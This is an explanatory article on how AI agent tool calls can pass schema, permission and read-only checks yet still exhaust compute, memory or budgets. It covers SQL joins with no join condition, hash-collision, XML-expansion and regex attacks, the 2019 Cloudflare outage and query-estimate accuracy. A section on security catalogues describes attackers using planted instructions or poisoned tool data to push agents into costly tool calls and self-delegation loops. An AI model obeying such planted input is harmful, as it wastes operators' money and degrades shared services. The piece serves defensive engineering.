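# Resource exhaustion by AI agent actions that pass validation

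## What a validator checks and what an action costs

Resource exhaustion means using a finite resource, such as memory or a spending budget, until a service fails or the money runs out. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, querying a database or running a command on a server, and ordinary software carries them out. Models make mistakes, and outsiders can mislead them, so developers usually add a validator, which is software that accepts or rejects each action before it runs. Most validators check whether an action is well formed and whether the agent has permission to take it. An action can pass both checks and still occupy a processor for hours, fill a disk or run up a large bill.

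A validator checks a request's form and permission, which depend only on the request itself. The action's cost also depends on the data the request acts on, how the computer carries it out, and the price someone charges for the work.

### From model output to execution

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a short structured message that names a tool and supplies the tool's arguments. The software around the model, called the host, reads the message and carries out the call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a public standard for this exchange. The announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample call that names the tool `search` and passes it one argument, "otters".

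Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, describes how they work. The host requests a list of tools from a tool server. The list gives each tool's name, description and input schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the arguments the tool accepts. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments. The host sends the call to the server, the server runs it, and the host adds the result to the model's next input. The model then chooses again, perhaps dozens of times in one task.

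A tool call can be validated at several points before it takes effect. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates this with a fictitious bank. Each call first goes through a gateway that allows only one tool, `transfer_funds`. The tool server then checks the arguments against a schema that requires an approval code for any transfer above 10,000 dollars. Finally, the ledger applies the bank's rules again. When the agent tried to transfer 12,500 dollars without a code, the server rejected the call and identified the missing field. The agent copied the code from the user's instructions, and the second attempt succeeded. Rejected calls can also consume resources, because the model has to run again whenever it is needed to repair the call. Caldeira therefore advises developers to cap the number of retries and block identical repeats of a failed call.

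### What the usual checks establish

All of these are structural checks, which test an action's form without running it. An argument schema specifies the required fields and their types, and it can also restrict their values. Restricting values can help limit resource use when the arguments are simple numbers. For example, a maximum of 100 on a page-size argument caps the size of the page. Such limits help much less when an argument is itself a program. One sample tool in the Model Context Protocol specification, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Its schema requires only that both be strings, so it accepts any query.

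A list of allowed tools determines which tools an agent may call, regardless of the arguments. For SQL, developers often add a parse-tree check. A parser turns the query into a tree of its grammatical parts, and the validator checks that the tree contains a single SELECT statement and names only permitted tables. The tree does not include the number of rows in those tables.

Read-only permission does not limit every kind of damage. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a read-only transaction blocks commands that change ordinary tables or the database's structure, but the *SET TRANSACTION* manual page warns that this "does not prevent all writes to disk". For instance, a sort too large for memory spills into temporary files. Tom Lane, one of the database's developers, explained on the project's mailing list that read-only status is a security mechanism and has no performance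 purpose. It is meant to stop changes that other transactions could see.

MCP also lets a server attach four hints to a tool, which indicate whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeat call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. None of the hints describes how many resources a call uses, and the tool definition has no other field for this. In a March 2026 Model Context Protocol post, the protocol's maintainers point out that an untrusted server can provide false hints, and they tell developers who need a guarantee to use sandboxing or network controls.

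Validation also uses computing resources. Schemas can nest alternatives inside alternatives, and a hostile schema can keep the validator busy for a long time. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore recommends limiting schema depth, the number of sub-schemas or the time each validation may take.

Structural checks save some money. The AWS guidance page *AGENTCOST04-BP03 Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results* recommends schema validation because a malformed call can incur charges and return nothing usable. The saving comes entirely from calls the validator rejects. For calls it accepts, AWS recommends other measures, including caches, automatic cutoffs and a retry budget.

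### The resources, and side effects

An action uses processor time and memory while it runs and frees both when it ends. A long computation slows everything else on the machine until it finishes. If an action needs more memory than the machine has, the operating system may kill a process, and not always the one that caused the shortage. Disk space is not freed when the action ends, so a full disk stays full until somebody deletes files.

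Unlike older programs, agents consume tokens, the words or fragments of words by which providers measure and bill model text. A tool's output becomes tokens in the model's next input, so a tool that does almost no work can be expensive if it returns a lot of text. Cloud companies also charge for computing and storage by use. Agents can use up quotas on other services too. If a mapping service allows an account 10,000 lookups a day and an agent makes all of them before noon, no other program on that account can make a lookup until midnight.

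A side effect is a change that an action leaves behind, such as a file, a sent message or a rented machine. Side effects need a separate count because they bear little relation to the work the action takes. Suppose a request to rent a server takes a fifth of a second and the server costs two dollars an hour. If nobody switches it off, the bill after 30 days is 1,440 dollars, and nobody could have predicted that by measuring the original request. A query, on the other hand, can use an hour of processor time and leave no lasting change.

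The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that servers with tools that keep state publish an expiry rule, such as deletion after 24 hours without activity, so that the model can take it into account. Its example is a shopping basket, which one call creates and later calls fill. The rule limits how long an idle basket survives, but not how many baskets an agent creates.

### Two queries that pass the same checks

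Take a shop whose database has a table of orders and a table of customers, each with 10,000 rows. An agent has permission to read both. It might send either of these queries:

```sql
SELECT o.id, c.name FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.id;

SELECT o.id, c.name FROM orders o, customers c;
```

The first query matches each order with the customer who placed it. The second omits the join condition, the clause that tells the database which rows belong together, but is still valid SQL. According to PostgreSQL's *Table Expressions*, a plain list of two tables yields every possible combination of their rows, so tables of N and M rows give N × M combinations. Here, both tables have 10,000 rows, which gives 100 million row pairs.

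| | Joined on the key | No join condition |
|---|---|---|
| Query argument is a string | pass | pass |
| Tool is on the allowed list | pass | pass |
| One SELECT, permitted tables only | pass | pass |
| Read-only transaction | pass | pass |
| Rows in the result | at most 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Size of the result at 100 bytes a row | at most 1 MB | 10 GB |
| Rows if both tables grow tenfold | at most 100,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

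The last row of the table matters for any system that approves a query once and then reuses it. The second query's text stays the same, but the resources it uses grow with the square of the data size.

This can happen by accident. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL services company, says that forgetting a join condition is a frequent mistake, and that if the query also sorts its output, the server must cache the whole result.

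A rule that every join must have a condition would catch this query and is probably worth having, but it would miss other queries that produce just as many rows. If the condition is always true, the join is still a full combination of the two tables. SQL also has a NATURAL JOIN, which matches rows on whatever column names the two tables share, and in PostgreSQL it produces a full combination when they share none. A validator that reads only the query text cannot detect this, because the column names are in the database's catalogue. Even a sensible-looking condition can fail to narrow the result. If the shop matches orders to customers by country, and all its business is in Denmark, the result is again 100 million pairs. Whether this happens depends on the contents of the rows, which no catalogue of tables and columns records in full.

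Capping the size of the answer does not limit the work a query requires either. If both queries return only a count, the database still has to work through 100 million pairs to compute the second count.

### Estimates, upper bounds, metering and hard limits

People who say that a system "limits" the cost of an action may mean any of four rather different things.

A cost estimate predicts the resources an action will use. Before running a query, a database makes this estimate from stored statistics about the tables and uses it to choose how to run the query. The estimate is easy for the query with no join condition, because the database only has to multiply two row counts. Other queries are much harder to predict. An estimate can be too low or too high, and nothing forces the query's actual use to match it.

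An upper bound is a figure that actual use cannot exceed if its stated assumptions hold. For an ordinary inner join of the two tables, the result cannot exceed 100 million rows as long as neither table grows. That bound is correct for both queries, but it is 10,000 times too high for the first and so of little use there. A tighter bound needs a further assumption. If each customer number occurs only once in the customer table, which the database can enforce, then every order matches at most one customer and the bound falls to 10,000 rows. Converting this into a bound on seconds would require assumptions about the machine and whatever else is running on it.

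Metering counts an action's resource use while it runs. It needs no prediction, but without a limit it only produces a log or an invoice. A hard limit stops the action when its use reaches a set amount. Suppose the shop's server can form 10 million row pairs a second and the operator allows each query five seconds. The query with no join condition would need ten seconds, so the server stops it halfway, after using five seconds of server time without producing an answer for the agent.

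An agent may well try again after the host stops one of its actions, so a time limit on each action bounds the running time of the whole task only if the number of actions is also limited. If an agent may take at most *n* actions and the host stops each one after *L* seconds, the total running time cannot exceed *n* × *L*. With 20 actions and five seconds each, that is 100 seconds.

The effect of a limit also depends on what it counts and where it is enforced. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls and recommends that clients set timeouts. A rate limit counts each of the shop's two queries as one call, regardless of how much work it takes. A client timeout ends the client's wait, but the database keeps running the query unless the server cancels it. A limit on running time doesn't prevent side effects such as renting the server in the earlier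 example, which was ready in a fifth of a second.

### Where the security catalogues place the problem

Resource exhaustion in general is a well-recognised risk. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard list of software weaknesses, has an entry for cases where an attacker can make a product consume far more resources than the attacker uses. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, keeps a copy of the broader entry, *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption*, which lists the number of known vulnerabilities as 5,473.

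Catalogues specific to AI also include resource exhaustion. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks security risks, put "Unbounded Consumption" tenth of ten in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The entry rose to sixth in the next edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. According to a security vendor's summary, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on a vote of practitioners and only one quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents, so the rise does not show that such incidents have become more common.

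OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the problem as an application that allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model. Read literally, this definition leaves out the shop's bad query, which needs only one inference, although the same entry recommends timeouts and caps on the number of actions, which would help. The 2026 text comes closer to covering the query. Invicti says the emphasis has shifted towards requests that cost the sender little and the victim a lot, with tool chains as one cause. It also reports that OWASP no longer considers a limit on the number of requests sufficient, and now asks for spending caps and circuit breakers (automatic cutoffs) at the agent level.

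OWASP's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), has no entry with resource exhaustion in its title. The closest entries are "Tool Misuse" and "Cascading Failures".

The closest match is in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers adversaries who use planted instructions or poisoned tool data to push an agent into resource-intensive tool calls, or into loops in which it keeps delegating work to itself. A neighbouring entry, *Resource-Intensive Queries*, notes that a few demanding requests may be harder to detect than a flood of small ones, which applies to the shop as well.

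ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, so every entry assumes an attacker. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes a broader risk in *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*. "Denial of wallet" normally means an attack that makes the victim pay for large amounts of metered service, but the FINOS description also fits a badly throttled agent loop that nobody set off on purpose. The most overlooked case is arguably the ordinary accident, in which an agent that nobody is attacking sends one permitted request that happens to be enormous.

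## Hash tables, XML and regular expressions: small valid inputs that caused outages

The shop's second query used a lot of resources because its result was enormous. Software can also do a lot of work to produce a tiny result, as programmers knew long before AI agents existed. In a complexity attack, an attacker chooses a small valid input that pushes an algorithm towards its worst-case running time or memory use. The best-documented cases involve hash tables, XML documents and regular expressions, all of which are still in everyday use. Such inputs can also cause outages by accident, as happened in the largest outage described here.

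### Hash tables

A hash table lets a program find a record by its key, such as a customer's name, without searching the whole collection. The table stores records in many buckets, and a short calculation called a hash function turns each key into a bucket number. To find a record, the program computes this number and searches only that bucket. When the keys spread evenly, each bucket holds only an item or two, and a lookup takes about as long in a table of a million records as in one of a hundred. But if all the keys fall into one bucket, the program has to check them one by one.

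The difference is largest when a program fills a table, because it usually checks whether each new key is already there. If the keys are spread evenly, adding *n* of them takes time proportional to *n*. If they all share a bucket, the program compares each new key with all the earlier ones, which takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 keys. Random keys practically never behave like this, so most programmers planned for the average case. But keys often come from strangers, as the field names in a web request do, and in 2003 many widely used hash functions were fixed and public, so an attacker could work out in advance which keys would collide.

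Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, tried this on real programs. Their clearest result came from Perl, a programming language with built-in hash tables. Perl 5.6.1 and 5.8.0 used different hash functions, and the researchers spent about an hour of processor time finding colliding strings for both. They then loaded about 90,000 strings from each set into each version. Each version took nearly two hours to load the strings made for it (6,506 seconds for 5.6.1 and 6,838 seconds for 5.8.0), but under two seconds to load the other set.

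All the strings were 24 characters long, so each set totaled only about 2 megabytes. Checking the strings' length or characters could not have distinguished a harmful set from a harmless one, because the harm depended on the receiving program's hash function.

Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, was affected much less. It took 14.57 minutes to process about 143,000 hostile addresses, compared with 10.55 minutes for random ones, and Crosby and Wallach admitted that this was no "smoking gun".

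The most worrying target was Bro (now called Zeek), which monitors a network for signs of intrusion. Bro used a hash table to record which ports each outside address had contacted. On the test machine it could normally process about 1,200 connection requests a second, but only 24 when the packets were chosen to collide in the table. Hostile traffic of 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, made Bro miss up to 71% of the packets it was supposed to inspect. An intruder could use this traffic to hide a second attack. Bro was already slow, and an ordinary flood of 400 kilobits a second would also have overwhelmed it, but the colliding packets needed only a twenty-fifth of that bandwidth.

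Some programs already had hard limits that helped. The Apache web server accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, too few for quadratic growth to matter. Daniel Bernstein's DNS cache, which stores the results of internet name lookups, stopped searching after 100 entries in one bucket and treated the item as missing. But capping a table's size was not always enough. Florian Weimer told the researchers that 400 packets a second could overload a four-processor Linux server, even though the table under attack had such a cap.

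Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, a technique from 1979, as a better remedy. The program picks a secret random key when it starts, and the key selects one hash function from a large family. The worst case still exists, but an attacker who does not know the key cannot choose inputs that trigger it. In preliminary tests with two Perl scripts, the change altered the running time by at most 10% in either direction.

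Many developers did not take the advice. In December 2011 oCERT (2011), a group that coordinated security reports for open-source software, published an advisory on a flaw "practically identical" to the one from 2003. It affected Java, PHP, Python, older versions of Ruby, the JavaScript engine V8, and web servers such as Apache Tomcat. Web frameworks commonly put submitted form fields into a hash table before the application's own code runs, so crafted requests could keep a processor fully occupied for up to several hours.

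The first fixes were incomplete. Python's developers added a random key but left it off by default in the versions they patched. Ruby 1.9 was not in the 2011 advisory because it already randomised its hash function, but it was in a later one, oCERT (2012), on the MurmurHash family of hash functions. Attackers could predict collisions in these functions even with a random key, so a stronger hash function was needed as well.

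Ruby's developers fixed this with SipHash, a function that Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) designed partly for hash tables. Its output should look random to anyone without its 128-bit secret key. Earlier functions with this property were slow on short strings. Hash tables mostly hold short strings, reportedly averaging under 10 bytes in Ruby on Rails web applications. SipHash processed a 16-byte input in 140 processor cycles, less than a tenth of a microsecond.

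Keyed hashing remains a remedy, but developers can lose its protection by accident. Version 24 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, brought the problem back when V8, its JavaScript engine, adopted a new hash function. According to Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025), attackers could produce collisions without knowing the key. V8's developers did not consider this a security vulnerability, but the Node.js project did and rated it high severity. Node.js (2026) traced the mistake to a configuration gap that left the new function's constants hard-coded.

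Another V8 flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21717* (2026) rates as medium severity, followed in March 2026. It made hash collisions between certain short strings easy to predict, and the most common trigger was parsing JSON, the text format that MCP tool calls use. A program has to parse JSON before it can check it against a schema, so a schema check would come too late to prevent the damage.

### XML documents

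XML is a text format for structured data, common in office documents, web feeds and business messages. An XML document can define abbreviations called entities, which the parser replaces with their full text. One entity can contain another, as when a standard copyright notice includes a company name. This nesting also lets a short document expand into an enormous one.

Suppose an XML document has *d* levels of entities above a piece of plain text, and each entity refers *k* times to the level below. The document needs about *k* × *d* references but expands to *k* to the power of *d* copies of the text. With eight references at each of six levels, 48 references produce 262,144 copies. Two more levels add 16 references and raise the total to nearly 17 million. Programmers call this attack "billion laughs", after an early example that repeated "lol" about a billion times.

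Such a document is well formed. The XML standard forbids an entity to refer to itself, directly or through other entities, and a parser can check for these loops. A document that passes this check has a finite expansion, but the parser may run out of memory long before completing it.

A better algorithm cannot help a program that needs the whole text, because writing 17 million copies takes at least 17 million steps. Developers have therefore relied on bans and limits. For example, version 1.1 (2000) of SOAP, a protocol for sending XML messages between servers, does not allow messages to contain a document type declaration, which is where authors define entities. This ban affects few SOAP users because messages between programs rarely need entities, but a publisher whose manuals are full of them could not adopt it.

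A cap on nesting depth doesn't catch an XML document that defines one long entity and refers to it thousands of times. The output grows with the square of the document's size, which is slower than exponential growth but still enough to fill a server's memory. Expat, a parser that many other programs include, instead compares the amount of expanded text with the size of the document. Since version 2.4.0, released in 2021, Expat has by default stopped when expansion multiplies the input more than a hundredfold and the total exceeds 8 megabytes. The 8-megabyte threshold allows small documents that use entities heavily to keep working. A 1-megabyte document can still grow to 100 megabytes, so an application with little memory needs a stricter setting.

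The same growth is possible in any format where one part of a document can refer to another. In 2019 the developers of Kubernetes, which manages programs across groups of servers, had to fix this problem in how it read YAML, a common configuration file format.

### Regular expressions

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings, such as strings that look like email addresses. Programs use regexes to check input, and an argument schema for an agent's tool can contain them.

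Many regex engines, the programs that compare patterns with text, work by backtracking. When a pattern allows more than one reading of the next character, the engine tries one and, if the match later fails, returns to the last choice and tries another. This becomes slow when the pattern allows many equivalent readings of the same text. If every character offers two choices, a string of *n* characters has 2ⁿ readings, which is about a thousand for 10 characters and a billion for 30. When two neighbouring parts of a pattern can match the same characters, the ambiguity is milder and the work grows with *n*², so 30 characters take on the order of 900 steps and 10,000 take 100 million.

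The engine stops as soon as it finds a match, so the strings that take longest to process are usually the ones that nearly match and fail at the end. A validator's pattern can therefore accept good input immediately but take hours to reject bad input.

Ken Thompson published a faster algorithm in 1968 that follows all possible readings at once. After each character, the engine keeps a list, without duplicates, of the positions in the pattern that it could have reached. The pattern limits the length of this list, so the time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, explains that many languages chose backtracking anyway because it makes extra features, such as backreferences, easy to add. A backreference requires a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part.

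*The Impact of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in Practice* (Davis, Coghlan and colleagues, 2018) measured how common the risky patterns are. The researchers extracted patterns from 448,402 JavaScript and Python packages, more than half of the two languages' main public registries. They used three research tools to find suspect patterns, then timed each one on increasingly long strings. They counted a pattern as risky if a match took more than ten seconds. About 1% of the distinct patterns qualified, 3,589 in JavaScript and 704 in Python, and 13,723 packages contained at least one. Match time grew exponentially with string length for only 6 to 7% of the risky patterns, and with the square of the length for about three quarters. Davis's doctoral thesis, *On the Impact and Defeat of Regular Expression Denial of Service* (2020), gives a higher figure for risky patterns, up to 10%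 of those in practical use.

Davis and colleagues also tested the warning signs that textbooks tell programmers to look for, such as one repetition inside another. More than 80% of the risky patterns had at least one sign, but so did many harmless ones. Of the patterns with a sign, 91% were harmless in JavaScript and 95% in Python. A structural check that rejected every pattern with a sign would therefore block about ten harmless patterns for each risky one in JavaScript, and 19 in Python. More careful analysis took so much time and memory that the researchers had to stop the detection tools after five minutes or one gigabyte per pattern.

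### The Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019

Cloudflare relays web traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. Its web application firewall checks requests against a long list of rules, so it acts as a validator for its customers' servers. On 2 July 2019, one new rule used up the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's network. Visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages, and Cloudflare reported that traffic fell by as much as 82%.

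*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is the company's own account. An engineer had changed a firewall rule that looks for malicious scripts. The change had been approved, had a rollback plan and had passed all its tests. An automatic process began to deploy it at 13:42 UTC, and it reached machines worldwide within seconds. The first alert came three minutes later. Some staff suspected a new kind of attack, but at 14:00 they identified the firewall as the cause. They shut it down worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. The shutdown took longer than it should have because the engineers' login system depended on the network that had failed.

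The tests had sent the firewall a huge collection of web requests to check whether it blocked the bad ones and let the good ones through. They did not measure processor use, and the test logs showed no increase in running time. Cloudflare also deployed the rule in a "simulate" mode, in which the firewall logs what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. This protected customers from wrong blocking decisions but did not save any processor time, because the firewall still had to evaluate the rule on live traffic. A safeguard against patterns that use too much processor time would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

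The number of steps the pattern needed grew more slowly than exponentially with the length of the input. On a simplified version of the costly part, Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps to match a string of three characters, 555 to match one of 22, and 4,067 for a string of 20 that did not match. The firewall handled so much traffic that a moderately inefficient pattern could cause the outage on ordinary requests.

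Cloudflare put the safeguard back and inspected all 3,868 rules by hand. It also planned to measure processor use in its tests, release rules in stages, and switch to a regex engine with a guaranteed running time. Staged release would confine the damage from a bad pattern to a few locations until someone noticed, though the pattern would still use as much processor time there.

### How much of the regex problem remains

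Most mainstream languages now have some defence. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the engines of nine languages and judged two safe, Go and Rust, which use Thompson's method. Python had no defence, and the other six had partial ones. JavaScript's V8 and Microsoft's .NET each include an engine that avoids backtracking, but developers have to switch it on. Ruby 3.2, released in 2022, began remembering by default which combinations of pattern position and text position it has already tried, so it does not repeat them. The change took about 1,100 lines of new code and uses extra memory. When the researchers ran 1,000 suspect patterns on old and new engines, exponential growth in matching time had disappeared in .NET and JavaScript but persisted for some patterns in Ruby and Java.

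The danger from deliberate attacks is less clear. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a real attack that exploited a slow regex. Cloudflare's outage was an accident, as was a similar one at the programmers' site Stack Overflow in 2016. Much of the research also assumes conditions that favor the attacker. The ten-second delays that Davis and colleagues measured could require strings of 100,000 to a million characters, whereas common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000, though request bodies can be much longer. Some developers dismiss reports of risky patterns as "malicious noise", which is a fair complaint when no outsider can get text to the pattern but a weaker reason to ignore the risk of accidents.

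### What each remedy costs legitimate users

| | Better algorithm | Ban on the construct | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tables | Keyed hashing: a small change in speed, and a less predictable order of items | Impractical, because nearly all software uses them | Cap on form fields: very large forms fail |
| XML entities | None, if the program needs the full text | No entity definitions: documents that use them fail | Cap on expansion: some documents with heavy repetition fail |
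| Regular expressions | Linear-time matching: no backreferences | No risky-looking patterns: mostly harmless ones fail | Cap on time, steps or input length: some slow or long matches fail |

Where a better algorithm exists, switching to it is usually the fix that disrupts users least. Keyed hashing, for example, affects few programs, mainly those that rely on the order in which a hash table lists its items, since that order can now change each time the program starts. Python's developers left the random key off in older versions for this reason.

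A regex engine that guarantees linear time has to reject backreferences, because computer scientists know of no fast general method for matching them. V8's newer engine passes patterns that contain them to the older engine. This keeps existing programs working, but those patterns lose the guarantee. An operator who needs it has to reject them.

A better algorithm can only remove wasted work. Hash lookups and regex matches both have short answers, so the extra hours came from inefficient ways of finding them. A fully expanded XML document is long whatever method produces it, and so is the result of the shop's query with no join condition. In such cases, a system can only ban the operation or limit it.

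Banning a construct lets users know in advance what will fail. A ban works well when the construct is easy to recognise and few people need it, as with entities in SOAP messages. It works badly for regexes because the visible warning signs are very common in harmless patterns.

Developers can set hard limits without predicting how much time or memory an input will use, but they have to decide how high to set them. Davis and colleagues call limiting the length of a regex's input a "Goldilocks problem", since too low a limit rejects valid input and too high a limit leaves the weakness in place. PHP's developers responded to the 2011 disclosure with a default limit of 1,000 variables per form. PHP drops any variables beyond the limit and gives a warning, so a user who submits a very large form can lose part of it. Developers seem to dislike this kind of trade-off. When Davis and colleagues reported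 risky patterns to package maintainers and showed them three ways to fix them, 48 reports led to repairs. Maintainers revised the pattern in 35 of these and replaced it with other code in 15, sometimes doing both, but limited the input in only three.

A limit can also fail to reflect how much computing work an action causes, as a rate limit on tool calls does. Ethereum, a blockchain that charges a fee for every operation, slowed down in 2016 when attackers bought operations priced far too low for the work they caused.

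If a validator reaches its own limit before it finishes checking a request, the operator must either reject the request, which may turn away a legitimate user, or let unchecked input through. Cloudflare chose the second option for its whole network when it shut down the firewall, and for 45 minutes it passed traffic to customers' websites without the firewall's checks, though its other protections stayed on.

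## PostgreSQL and the Join Order Benchmark: how accurate query cost estimates are

Unlike regex engines, which start matching without estimating how long it will take, databases estimate the cost of a query before running it. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command prints the predicted rows and cost of each step without executing the query. One safeguard for an agent that writes SQL is to run EXPLAIN first and reject any query whose predicted cost is too high. Whether this works depends on how wrong the predictions can be, which database researchers have measured in detail.

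### From table statistics to a cost

An SQL query describes a result but not how to compute it. The database's optimizer chooses the steps, called a plan. It decides, for example, whether to read a whole table or find rows through an index, and in which order to join the tables. It estimates the cost of many plans and picks the one with the lowest estimate. PostgreSQL does this in a fairly traditional way, which is one reason Leis, Gubichev and colleagues used it in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015), an influential study of how accurate these estimates are.

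The estimate starts with statistics that PostgreSQL's ANALYZE command collects from a sample of each table. For each column, ANALYZE stores the approximate number of distinct values, a list of the most common values with their frequencies, and a histogram of how the other values are spread. By default, the list and the histogram have about 100 entries each.

The optimizer uses these statistics to estimate the selectivity of each filter, which is the fraction of rows the filter keeps. If 1% of the shop's orders go to the Danish town of Skagen, a filter for Skagen has a selectivity of 0.01. The optimizer multiplies the selectivity by the number of rows in the table to predict the number of rows in the result. Database researchers call the number of rows the cardinality, and they call predicting it cardinality estimation.

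For a join on equal values, the basic formula multiplies the two row counts and divides by the number of distinct values in the join column, using whichever table has more of them:

predicted rows = (rows in A × rows in B) ÷ (larger number of distinct values)

In the shop, 10,000 orders and 10,000 customers with 10,000 distinct customer numbers give 10,000 × 10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 rows, which is correct.

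Finally, the optimizer turns row counts into a cost. For each step, PostgreSQL multiplies the number of disk pages and rows by their weights and adds the results. By default, reading a page in sequence has a weight of 1 and processing a row has a weight of 0.01. If the 10,000 orders fill 100 pages, the cost of scanning them all is 100 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 200 units. These units are arbitrary, and the optimizer uses them to compare plans for the same query, not to predict running time in seconds.

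### The independence assumption

Suppose the shop grows to a million orders, and an agent asks for those with the delivery town Skagen and the postcode 9990. Each filter alone keeps 1% of the rows. PostgreSQL treats the filters as independent and multiplies the two percentages, so it predicts that 0.01% of the orders, or 100 rows, will pass both. But 9990 is Skagen's postcode. If both filters match exactly the same orders, 10,000 rows will pass, and the prediction is a hundred times too low.

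Researchers usually report such errors as a q-error, which is the larger of estimate ÷ actual and actual ÷ estimate. A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1. The Skagen estimate has a q-error of 100. An estimate of a million rows would have the same q-error, because the measure doesn't distinguish between estimates that are too high and too low.

Errors multiply when the query joins tables. Suppose the shop also has a million customers, 1% of whom live in Skagen, and the agent asks for orders delivered to Skagen and placed by customers who live there, again filtering each table by both town and postcode. PostgreSQL predicts 100 matching orders and 100 matching customers. The join formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 rows, which PostgreSQL rounds up to one. If people in Skagen place all the orders delivered there, the query actually returns 10,000 rows. Before rounding, the estimate is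 a million times too low. A factor of 100 comes from the filters on orders, another from the filters on customers, and a third from the link between where customers live and where their orders are delivered.

Databases could store statistics on pairs of columns, but few do so by default. Abo Khamis, Olteanu and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation*, point out that there are too many pairs: a table with 20 columns has 190. It is also unclear how to combine statistics from several pairs when a query filters on three columns. Statistics on one table also don't capture the third factor in the example, because that link is between two tables.

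### What the Join Order Benchmark measured

Before 2015, researchers mostly tested optimizers on artificial data. Programs generated values that were evenly spread and unrelated, which is what optimizers assume when making estimates. Leis and colleagues instead used a May 2013 copy of the Internet Movie Database, which had 21 tables and took up 3.6 gigabytes as text, with 36 million rows in the largest table. Real data like this contains many related values. For example, actors born in Paris tend to appear in French films.

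The researchers wrote 113 queries with between 3 and 16 joins, eight on average. A typical query retrieves the ratings and release dates of all films made by American companies. The data and queries together make up the Join Order Benchmark (JOB). The researchers loaded the data into PostgreSQL, a research system called HyPer and three unnamed commercial databases. They collected each system's predictions for every intermediate step, more than 100,000 in all, and ran counting queries to get the true numbers.

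Predictions for filters on a single table were mostly good. PostgreSQL's median q-error was 1.00, and 95% of its estimates were within a factor of about six, though the worst was off by a factor of 207. Joins were much harder:

| Number of joins | PostgreSQL estimates wrong by a factor of 10 or more | Same for the best commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

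All five systems were routinely wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The errors grew exponentially with the number of joins, and most were underestimates. One commercial system often predicted a single row for queries with more than two joins.

Replacing PostgreSQL's sampled counts of distinct values with exact ones made the join estimates vary a little less but fall even further below the true values. The sampled counts had been too low, which raised the join estimates and happened to offset part of the underestimation.

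To find out how much the errors mattered, Leis and colleagues modified PostgreSQL so that they could supply the row counts it used for planning. They ran each query twice, once with the plan PostgreSQL chose from its own estimates and once with the plan it chose from the true row counts. About 65% of the queries took less than twice as long with the estimates. Another 25% took two to ten times as long, and about 11% took more than ten times as long, with half of those taking more than 100 times as long. Most plans were therefore acceptable, even though many of the estimates used to choose them were badly wrong.

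The worst plans were caused by nested-loop joins without an index, which compare every row of one input with every row of the other. This is fast if one input has a single row but extremely slow if both have a million. PostgreSQL chose these joins when it predicted very few rows, even if the predicted advantage over a safer method was tiny. After the researchers disabled them, every query finished.

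They also found queries that were slow because PostgreSQL had made a hash table too small, based on a low row estimate. Too many rows then landed in each bucket, as in the attacks of 2003, though nobody had chosen the keys maliciously. PostgreSQL 9.5 resizes the table while the query runs. With both changes, fewer than 4% of the queries took more than twice as long as with the true row counts. However, the database had few indexes. When the researchers added more, which gave the optimizer more chances to choose a bad plan, 40% of the queries took at least twice as long as with the true counts.

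The cost formula caused comparatively little error. When it was given the true row counts, predicting running time from cost with a straight line had a median error of 38%, and adjusting the formula's weights for data held in memory cut this to 30%. A very simple formula that mainly counted rows worked nearly as well.

### The same question ten years later

When Leis, Gubichev and colleagues returned to the subject in *Still Asking* (2025), ten years of further research had not made predicted row counts decisively more accurate. The paper quotes Guy Lohman, who spent his career on query optimization at IBM. In his experience, the cost formula adds errors of at most 30%, but predicted row counts can be wrong by "many orders of magnitude".

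The biggest practical change was that databases had come to depend less on estimates. Some systems now reorder certain joins during a query, after seeing how many rows arrive, or change how they send data between servers, and such techniques have become more common. They make bad estimates less harmful but no more accurate, so they help people who want fast queries more than people who want to know the cost in advance.

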